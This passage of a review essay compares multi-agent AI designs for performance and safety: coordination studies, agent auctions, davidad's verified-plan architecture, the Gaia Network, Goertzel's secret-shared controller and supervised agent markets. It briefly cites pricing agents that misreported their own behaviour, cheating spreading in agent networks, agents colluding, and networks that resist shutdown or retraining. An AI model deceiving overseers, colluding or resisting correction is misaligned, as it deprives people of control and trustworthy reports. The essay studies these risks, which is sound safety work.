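Kim and colleagues' most widely quoted figures are for error amplification, which they report as 17.2 times for independent teams, 7.8 times for peer-to-peer teams, 5.1 times for hybrids and 4.4 times for centralised teams. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the text the agents produced, rather than how much more often the teams failed. Overall, independent teams solved 37.0% of tasks and single agents 46.6%, so the teams failed about 1.2 times as often as single agents.

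Checking by an orchestrator or by peers reduced some kinds of mistakes. Agents working alone failed to use information they had already established in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, compared with 11.2% for peer-to-peer teams and 8.3% for centralised teams. However, coordination failed more often in peer-to-peer teams (3.2%) than in centralised ones (1.8%).

Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts a system's score from the model's general ability, the number of tools, the number of agents and several measures of coordination. It explained about 37% of the variation in results it hadn't been fitted to (R² = 0.373). A much simpler version without the measures of coordination explained 36%. The full formula correctly predicted the best team structure for 87% of the held-out cases, but when the researchers tried it on three newer models, it wrongly predicted every time that the hybrid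 would do best.

They describe a ceiling effect as their most reliable finding, with extra agents no longer helping once a single agent solves about 45% of tasks. The statistics support this less firmly than they suggest. The formula's ceiling term is no longer significant (p = 0.105) after a correction for having only six kinds of task. The term that remains significant shows only that teams do better on tasks that single agents already do well. Office tasks are an exception to the ceiling, since single agents solved 62.9% of them and peer-to-peer teams still did slightly better.

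More importantly, the agents in every team had one owner and the same goal, so none of them could profit by withholding a finding or misleading a teammate. The study therefore compares ways of communicating, without the problems that self-interest would add in a network with separate owners. It also did not test Hayek's main reason for preferring a market, because all the agents had the same tools and could look up the same information.

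### Stronger models and larger teams

The three newer models give an early indication of whether the results will last. On web research, teams still did better than single agents, but neither team structure was consistently better than the other. GPT-5.2 solved 45% of tasks alone and 48% in either a peer-to-peer or a centralised team. Gemini 3 Pro solved 36% alone, 50% with peers and 44% with an orchestrator, while Gemini 3 Flash solved 34% alone, 40% with peers and 48% with an orchestrator.

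A team's gain can come from answering a question several times rather than from communicating. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) separates the two effects in an audit of nine studies, including Kim and colleagues'. In one of these studies, across 14 combinations of model and test, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a majority vote of five answers produced without debate 74.7%. Across the audit, teams scored an average of 4.2 percentage points lower than single agents that had multiple attempts or a matched budget.

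Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proves that if all the agents have the same evidence, their messages can't add any information about the answer. Talking may still help by making the agents think for longer, but a single agent could also think for longer. A network has an informational advantage only if its members know different things, which was Hayek's starting point.

Even then, the agents have to use the information they receive. In one of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's tests, each agent received a different part of the evidence for a multiple-choice question. Their debates produced worse answers than either debates with mismatched messages or random guessing. This was a single experiment with an open model, so stronger models may do better.

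Larger teams have recently been more successful. Kim and colleagues predicted that communication would overwhelm teams of more than three or four agents on a fixed budget, and their formula implies that eight agents would need about 15 times as many turns as one. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), eight agents needed only 5.4 times as many. Going from one agent to sixteen raised the score on the same web-research benchmark from 38.1% to 65.3%, and the paper's method outperformed competing methods that used the same amount of computation.

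*Agensh* (2026) tested self-organised teams of GPT-5.6 agents on five large programming tasks. The share of tests their programs passed rose from 19.3% with one agent to 28.8% with 128. All the teams had six hours, but the larger ones could use far more computing power in that time. The result shows that extra agents can save time, but it doesn't show that they use a fixed amount of computing power efficiently.

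Agents that organise themselves may also end up partly centralised. The agents in *Avalon-M1* (2026), which learned from rewards for the whole group, came to send most private messages through a hub.

The best structure may depend on the task. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that central supervision is better for structured programming tasks with a clear test of success, and that decentralised coordination is better for open-ended exploration. Kim and colleagues' results on software repair and web research are consistent with this, though the differences are small.

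### Paid agents against a central controller

*Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison so far between paid agents and directed agents. It uses the bucket brigade, in which each agent buys the unfinished work from the previous one. Its agents learned to bid to maximise their profit, unlike the agents in *Economy of Minds*, whose bids never changed.

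They first tested a simulated chain of translators without competition. The cheapest route from French to Korean went through Spanish and English and cost $0.04. With only one translator for each pair of languages, buyers could bid almost nothing for the previous translator's work. The earlier translators couldn't cover their costs and went bankrupt, which left fewer bidders, and eventually the market failed. With four competing translators for each pair, every bidding method they tried kept the market working.

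Too much competition would also be a problem. Chang and colleagues' proof of efficient bidding needs identical copies of every agent, but competition between the copies would remove all the profit, so no outside owner would have a reason to join. Gemp and colleagues instead used agents with different costs, prompts and data, which allowed a profit while keeping bids reasonably close to the value of the work.

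Their main test gave agents different information. Eight publisher agents searched four separate collections of documents, with two agents competing on each collection, and a sales agent wrote the final answer. They compared this network with a single controller that searched and reasoned step by step.

| System | Correct answers (%) | Cost per task (cents) |
|---|---|---|
| Controller, small model | 48.4 | 0.035 |
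| Market, small model, best bidding method | 73.4 | 0.102 |
| Market, small model, other bidding method | 40.0 | 0.053 |
| Controller, large model | 78.8 | 1.060 |

With the best bidding method, the market scored 25 points more than a controller using the same model, and came within about 5 points of the larger model at a tenth of the cost. With the other method, a standard learning algorithm called PPO, the market did worse than that controller. Agents using PPO kept bidding too low as the competition got stronger, because winning at a smaller profit than before counted as a failure in their training.

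The market's advantage was smaller on other tasks. On questions that required combining facts from two paragraphs, the market scored 85.0% and the small controller scored 84.8%, but the market cost about eight times as much. On competition mathematics problems, agents bid for the right to check or improve an answer, and the market scored 74.8%. A language model that decided centrally when to do more work scored 72.6% at a similar cost.

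Markets did better here than in Fradkin and Krishnan's coding experiment, where the difference between bidding and a central router was within the noise. One likely reason is that Gemp and colleagues trained their agents to bid instead of asking them to estimate their own abilities. In the tests with language models, the agents also based their bids on a central assessor model's evaluation of each task. Fradkin and Krishnan had expected agent markets to need a central scorer of this kind.

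Differences in training also make it hard to tell how much the payments contributed. The bidding agents learned from repeated rewards, while the controllers relied on prompts alone. A central router trained on the same rewards might have performed as well. The agents also considered only their next transaction, and Gemp and colleagues leave malicious bidding and collusion for future work, so the experiments don't show how well the market would perform if agents tried to cheat.

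## Is a distributed network safer than a centralised design?

An AI system that performs well can still do harm if it pursues the wrong goal or the wrong people control it. Two proposals would guard against this by testing an AI's plans on a model of the world before anyone carries them out. One would build a single model for everybody to rely on, while the other would link many models with different owners, who would earn credit for sharing useful knowledge.

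### One model and a proof

The single-model design comes from David Dalrymple, a software engineer who writes as davidad. He published it in 2022 in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. It would work roughly like this:

1. Scientists and AI systems build a detailed mathematical model of the world that people can understand and review.
2. Representatives of the people affected use the model's terms to state what they want and which outcomes they want to rule out.
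3. An AI system searches for plans that do well by these standards.
4. A checking program tries to prove that, according to the model, a plan is very unlikely to lead to a forbidden outcome.
5. The representatives bargain over the plans and decide whether to put one into action.

The model would give ranges instead of single probabilities. Suppose the representatives accept a 1% risk of disaster, and estimates of a plan's risk range from 0.1% to 3% across different versions of the model. The plan fails because even the highest estimate can't exceed 1%. The proof therefore protects people as long as one of the versions is close to reality, but it doesn't cover a danger that every version leaves out.

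Davidad's design would use separate AI services, rather than one all-purpose AI, to write the model, propose plans and check them. In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler also prefers "open agencies" under human guidance to opaque single agents. But davidad's design is still centralised, because its services would all work from one model and carry out one top-level plan.

The proposal rests on several unproven assumptions, including that people could understand a model detailed enough to be useful. davidad expects that if one of them is wrong, this will become clear before deployment, so the attempt would fail without causing a catastrophe. One critic called the plan far too ambitious and suggested starting with much simpler simulated worlds, and davidad agreed to start there. Others doubted that the method could prove even a robot factory safe.

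### A network of models

Rafael Kaufmann and Roman Leventov proposed the Gaia Network in December 2023 as a simpler, more gradual route to the same goal. Each member would run a statistical model of something it knows well, such as the fields of one farm, and update it as new observations came in. The model could take its starting assumptions from other members' results, which the network would combine into a weighted estimate. In return, the member would publish what it had learned from its own data, without having to publish the data itself. The network could include rival models of the same thing.

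To check an AI's plan, a program would query the relevant models, simulate the results and estimate the probability of harm. Kaufmann and Leventov call this safety check a "fringe benefit", because farmers, scientists and companies would already have built the network for their own purposes. They also argue that many small models, each in constant contact with the thing it describes, would be harder to fool than one enormous model.

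### Free energy as a unit of account

Gaia would measure the value of a contribution by how much it reduces the free energy of other members' models. Free energy is a statistical measure of how badly a model fits observations. It combines surprise, −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to what happened, with a penalty for updating the model in a way that departs from Bayes' rule.

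Suppose a farmer thinks there is a 50% chance that a new strain of maize resists drought. A resistant strain survives a dry year 90% of the time and an ordinary one 30% of the time, so under the farmer's model the chance of survival in a dry year is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. Another farm then reports that its crop of the same strain survived a dry year. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the strain is resistant rises to 0.45/0.6 = 0.75. The predicted chance of survival rises to 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3, which is also 0.75.

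If the farmer's own crop survives, the model's free energy is −ln 0.75 = 0.288. Without the report it would have been −ln 0.6 = 0.511, so the other farm gets credit for the difference, 0.223. If the crop dies, the other farm loses 0.470, although its report was true. On average it gains about 0.05, if 0.75 is the right probability.

A trader would receive the same amounts under the logarithmic market scoring rule with b = 1. In simple cases like this, Gaia's unit is therefore a familiar way of paying for forecasts, with a less familiar penalty for poor updating. For example, if the farmer had no report, saw the crop survive and still thought the chance of resistance was 50%, the free energy would be 0.655 instead of 0.511.

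In Gaia, unlike in a prediction market, each member that receives a contribution calculates how much the contribution helped its own model. A member that had to pay based on that benefit would have a reason to understate it.

The credits are also hard to compare. A second farmer might start with a model that wrongly put the chance of survival at 0.1, then adopt the same forecast of 0.75. If the crop survived, this farmer would credit the report with 2.01, nine times as much as the first farmer for the same information. A large gain in accuracy also may not improve any decision. Kaufmann and Leventov therefore have members calculate a second quantity, expected free energy, which scores a plan partly by how likely it is to bring about the outcomes the member prefers.

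They accept that credits are subjective and that modelling habits differ between fields. They suggest a conversion factor for each field and local exchange rates between members, but leave how to turn these accounts into actual prices for later work. Whoever set the conversion factors would have considerable influence over which research earned money.

### Would the truth win out?

Each member would decide how much weight to give each source. A member's trust model might add up the credit others had given a source, follow chains of trust between members, look for patterns that suggest fraud, or assess a study by its code, its publisher's credentials and outside checks. Two members could therefore draw different conclusions from the same contributions, though Kaufmann and Leventov expect members to converge on the trust models that work best.

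Kaufmann and Leventov argue that if members can filter out false contributions, new observations will gradually correct the remaining errors and the network's knowledge will approach the truth. They also argue that if the network already contains a lot of true knowledge, members can use it to detect false contributions with little effort. Because the record is permanent, a large number of bad models adds noise but can't erase good ones, and members can go back and reweigh old contributions. They call this a heuristic argument and compare the process to the immune system and open-source software.

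The permanent record is a strength, but each half of the argument relies on the other, so a network that began with mostly false models could learn to trust the wrong sources. Frequent observations can break this circularity, as when a farmer finds out every year whether the crop survived. But there is no record of past AI catastrophes to test forecasts against, so the argument is weakest for the safety check.

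Shared errors are a further problem. In the maize example, one successful trial triples the odds that the strain is resistant. If three farms each reported the same trial as their own, the odds would rise to 27 to 1 and the farmer would be 96% sure instead of 75%. Members don't have to share their data, so the farmer might not notice the repetition. And if every farm relied on the same faulty satellite measurements, adding farms would increase the network's confidence but not its accuracy. Kaufmann and Leventov recognise the related danger that a model with too rigid a structure may rule out the truth from the start, after which no evidence can correct it.

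Some members would also profit from misleading others. A landowner selling carbon credits earns more by overstating how much carbon the soil holds, and may never face an independent measurement. Free-energy credits would deter this only if they were worth more to the landowner than the extra sales. Kaufmann and Leventov list collusion as an open problem, though they hope careful design can prevent it. They also warn that open competition could push members to make their agents more general and powerful, a possible extra risk compared with davidad's plan.

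### What became of the two proposals

The company Digital Gaia built a prototype, Fangorn, in the first half of 2023. Each node was responsible for one piece of land. It chose a suitable model, predicted the land's condition and exchanged estimates with other nodes. The partners included Savimbo, an organisation that manages community-led farming projects in Colombia. GPT-4 helped turn experts' knowledge into a statistical model. The model used the projects' own reports and public satellite data to assess the projects' environmental benefits for donors and buyers of credits.

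Kaufmann and Leventov's team says that users of the pilot kept asking for a finished version, which suggests demand for the assessments. But the prototype didn't fully implement the free-energy economy or the trust models, the parts meant to keep self-interested members honest, so it provides no real evidence that these parts work.

Critics mostly doubted that anyone would join. One said the plan required scientists, businesses and the public to change how they work before AI became dangerous, although most scientists barely know Bayesian methods, and asked why AI companies would agree to it. Leventov conceded that uptake by people alone was unlikely and that the network would need AI tools to do most of the work. He added that davidad's plan depended on such tools even more, and that every AI safety proposal has to persuade companies. He expected something like Gaia to emerge almost by default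 once enough organisations used compatible models. The critic replied that this relied on many hidden premises and that a convincing working product would be a better answer.

Another critic asked what a user would gain from joining the network instead of building the same tool alone. With few members, the network offered little or no advantage. In early 2024 it still didn't exist on a large scale, and its supporters were looking for partners and funding.

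davidad's ideas attracted far more money. They led to Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the British research funder ARIA, but the programme has moved away from the original plan. It set out to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a mathematically verified "gatekeeper". Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), reports that timely international agreement on this has become less likely and that the programme now aims to make society more resilient. It also moved £18 million from training specialised AI to developing general tools for mathematical proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad explains that AI had advanced faster than he expected, so many of the necessary abilities would probably arrive without the programme's help.

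Nora Ammann now directs the programme, with davidad as technical adviser. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme now focuses its applications on cybersecurity and has dropped a planned funding round for systems that control physical equipment. An earlier American programme provided evidence for this narrower aim by showing that formal proofs can make software much more secure. Proving that a plan is safe for the whole world is still untested.

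### Arguments for spreading AI out

If everyone relies on one model or controller, a single mistake or successful attack can affect everyone. The AI researcher Richard Ngo describes centralised agents as more efficient and distributed ones as more robust. A group that coordinates through a leader, for example, is vulnerable to anyone who can impersonate or take over that leader. Ngo acknowledges that robustness is hard to define precisely, because it means coping with situations nobody predicted.

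The benefit depends on the parts failing independently. If two checkers' errors were as closely correlated as those of the language models Kohli tested, many of the dangerous plans that got past one would also get past the other. Experiments also show that agents can correct one another. For example, honest agents' warnings reduced cheating in Vaid's networks, but the same links let cheating spread.

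A network may also be easier to inspect. *AGIs as collectives*, by Ngo, compares a single artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, with a group of AIs that together are equally capable. Members of the group need a common language to share information, and people might be able to read it, whereas the parts of a single AI can develop private codes. Limiting how much the members can send might make their messages clearer. One reader objected that agents under such a limit would compress their messages, and that well-compressed messages look like random noise. Both arguments are theoretical. The closest evidence comes from earlier experiments in which pricing agents sometimes gave misleading accounts of their own behaviour, so readable messages aren't always honest.

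Ngo also suggests that a group would be less likely to pursue a single dangerous goal, because its members may want different things. But competition between members could make the group more dangerous. Ngo compares this to competition between companies, which makes humanity more dangerous to chimpanzees even though no company sets out to harm them.

Some evidence suggests that distributed networks may not spread power as widely as hoped. In Bittensor, a small number of wallets held most of the stake, and a foundation held the three keys needed to change the rules.

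### Arguments for a single controller

A centralised system has an obvious owner to hold responsible. In a distributed network, many agents may each contribute only a small part of a harmful result. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues call this the "problem of many hands" in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They point out that company law handles a similar problem by holding the firm liable instead of each employee. That could work for a group of agents with a legal owner, but not for a loose network without one.

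A single controller can also apply the same standards everywhere. In a competitive network, safety checks take time and money, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones. Something similar happened in Karten and colleagues' price wars, where instructing only some of the firms not to sell below cost did little good. Those firms were protecting their profits rather than the public, but costly safety rules could fail in the same way.

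A single AI may also be easier to correct, because its developer can retrain it towards a new goal by the same method that produced the old one. Ngo explains that this is harder for a group whose members learned separately, because an agent that starts to learn a new skill may disrupt the others. The group's reward then falls, and the agent learns to stop trying. A network can also be hard to shut down, because somebody has to find every task that its agents have passed on to others.

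Centralisation also prevents a race between members, but not between rival centralised systems. Some of Ngo's critics think a world with many powerful AIs can't last, because the first one able to stop its rivals would do so. Others suggest that separate agents with identical values would have no reason to lie to one another and could cooperate without a controller. Ngo replies that such agents might still be unsure whether the others shared their values, which would bring back many of the usual problems of trust. No experiment has settled these questions for AIs that powerful.

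Ngo concludes in *AGIs as collectives* that how developers train the individual AIs probably matters most, and that if the training is the same, it is unclear whether a group or a single system would be safer.

### Goertzel's case and its weak point

Ben Goertzel, who works on the decentralised AI platform SingularityNET, is much more confident that open networks are safer. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, he argues that a company's good intentions offer little protection, because whoever holds a model can retrain it and its use is decided by whoever deploys it. An AI that serves its developer or one government may also act against everyone else. He rejects proposals for a monitored pause in AI development because they assume advanced AI will need huge, easily identified data centres. His system, Hyperon, is meant to run on ordinary computers around the world with no central owner.

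The last point depends on Hyperon reaching the abilities Goertzel hopes for. If it did, it would also make dangerous AI harder to monitor, so the point counts more clearly against pauses than in favour of open networks. Goertzel himself says decentralisation isn't automatically safe and only rules out certain problems.

Goertzel concedes that open networks have a serious weakness, because somebody could copy part of one, remove its beneficial goals and insert their own. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, he proposes to prevent this by making the network's most dangerous abilities impossible to copy from any one place. He would divide the key component, the controller that chooses the next step of reasoning, into secret pieces and spread them over many computers.

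For example, three computers could hide the number 7 by holding 4, 8 and 5, which add up to 17, and using only the last digit of the total. If the numbers are chosen at random, anyone who steals two of them learns nothing about the secret. Secure multiparty computation also lets the computers calculate with their pieces without revealing them. Goertzel's network would disclose only the next reasoning step, so there would be no complete controller for a thief to copy. Most of the other reasoning would run without encryption, because encrypted calculation is slow.

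Goertzel is open about the limits of this scheme:

- An authorised group can still use the network for harm.
- An attacker could watch the network's outputs for a long time and train an imitation.
- One party with enough false identities could gain control of the required group.
- A single careless log file could expose the secret.
- The protection would be weak at first, before the network had built up valuable shared knowledge.

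The number of computers required to run the controller also creates a trade-off. If any 60 out of 100 can run it, 41 can stop it in an emergency by refusing to take part, but 60 colluding computers can use it as they like. A higher threshold makes misuse harder but lets fewer refusals or breakdowns stop the system. Hiding the controller from thieves also hides it from inspectors, although Goertzel's design includes audit records and human review. The idea has not yet been proven in a working system.

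### Markets with supervision

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a middle course. They think AGI might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that can together do things none of them can do alone. For example, one agent could find the news and company filings for a financial report, another could extract the figures, a third could analyse them and a fourth could direct the work and write the summary. If such a network gradually became capable of almost anything, there might be no clear moment when anyone noticed, and testing each agent separately wouldn't reveal the change.

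They would therefore have agents trade inside a controlled market. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) calls this a sandbox economy and uses "permeability" for how much it and the outside world can affect each other. A completely sealed market would be safer but of little use, so Tomašev and colleagues would allow limited, monitored connections. They add four layers of protection:

| Layer | Examples |
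|---|---|
| Market rules | Registered identities, reputations, stakes, taxes on harmful side effects, automatic trading halts |
| Standards for each agent | Alignment, resistance to manipulation, a reliable way to stop it |
| Monitoring | Human overseers, simulated attacks, searches for groups that are becoming unusually capable |
| Outside regulation | Legal liability, insurance, limits on concentrated power, international agreements |

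If four layers each missed 10% of dangerous events independently, only 0.01% would get past all four. If a shared weakness made every layer miss the same events, 10% would still get through. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that their layers must fail for largely different reasons, but nobody has measured whether they would.

One of the taxes would charge agents for adding repetitive material to a shared database, because repetition makes useful material harder to find. Adding an entry that was 95% redundant would cost much more than adding a new and verifiable one. Like marginal payment, this tax could discourage independent checks as well as copying. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that some redundancy is useful and that the fee would have to suit the problem.

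Some researchers suggest that a market of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers could regulate visible transactions instead of trying to understand one system's internal reasoning. They offer this as an argument rather than a finding, and say that many of the measures for governing such a market still need to be developed.

The plan also brings back much of the central control that open networks are meant to avoid. Every agent would need an identity in a central directory, linked to a legally verified owner, which would make Sybil attacks much harder. Overseers would keep some of their warning thresholds secret so that agents couldn't stay just below them. But if a powerful group, or the AI network itself, took over these controls, it could switch them off or use them against others. Tomašev and colleagues want the overseers to be accountable but leave open how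 to achieve that.

*Institutional AI* responds to their call for practical standards with its governance graph, which sets out rules that agents must follow. Aiersilan and Savitt (2026) provide more direct evidence on taxes and trading halts in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*. They simulated small groups of honest and dishonest agents, gave each interaction a probability of being beneficial, and measured harm as the average probability that an accepted interaction was harmful.

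Total welfare was more than 40% lower under strict rules than in the unregulated baseline, and the system was no safer. The strict scenario also had more dishonest agents and different payoffs, so the rules may not explain the whole difference. Trading halts worked best with a moderate threshold, because a very sensitive one stopped too much useful activity.

Charging agents for the harm they caused had an even larger effect, reducing total welfare from 262 to −67 without changing measured harm. The payoff formula helps explain this. At the baseline settings, an interaction with a 60% chance of being beneficial produces an expected surplus of 0.8, which the two agents share, and expected harm to others of 0.8. If each agent is charged for all the harm, each ends up with 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. An agent that could learn would start refusing such deals, but these agents followed fixed scripts, so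 they couldn't respond to the charge. Aiersilan and Savitt report that in related experiments where the system could adapt, the same kind of charge reduced harm and increased welfare.
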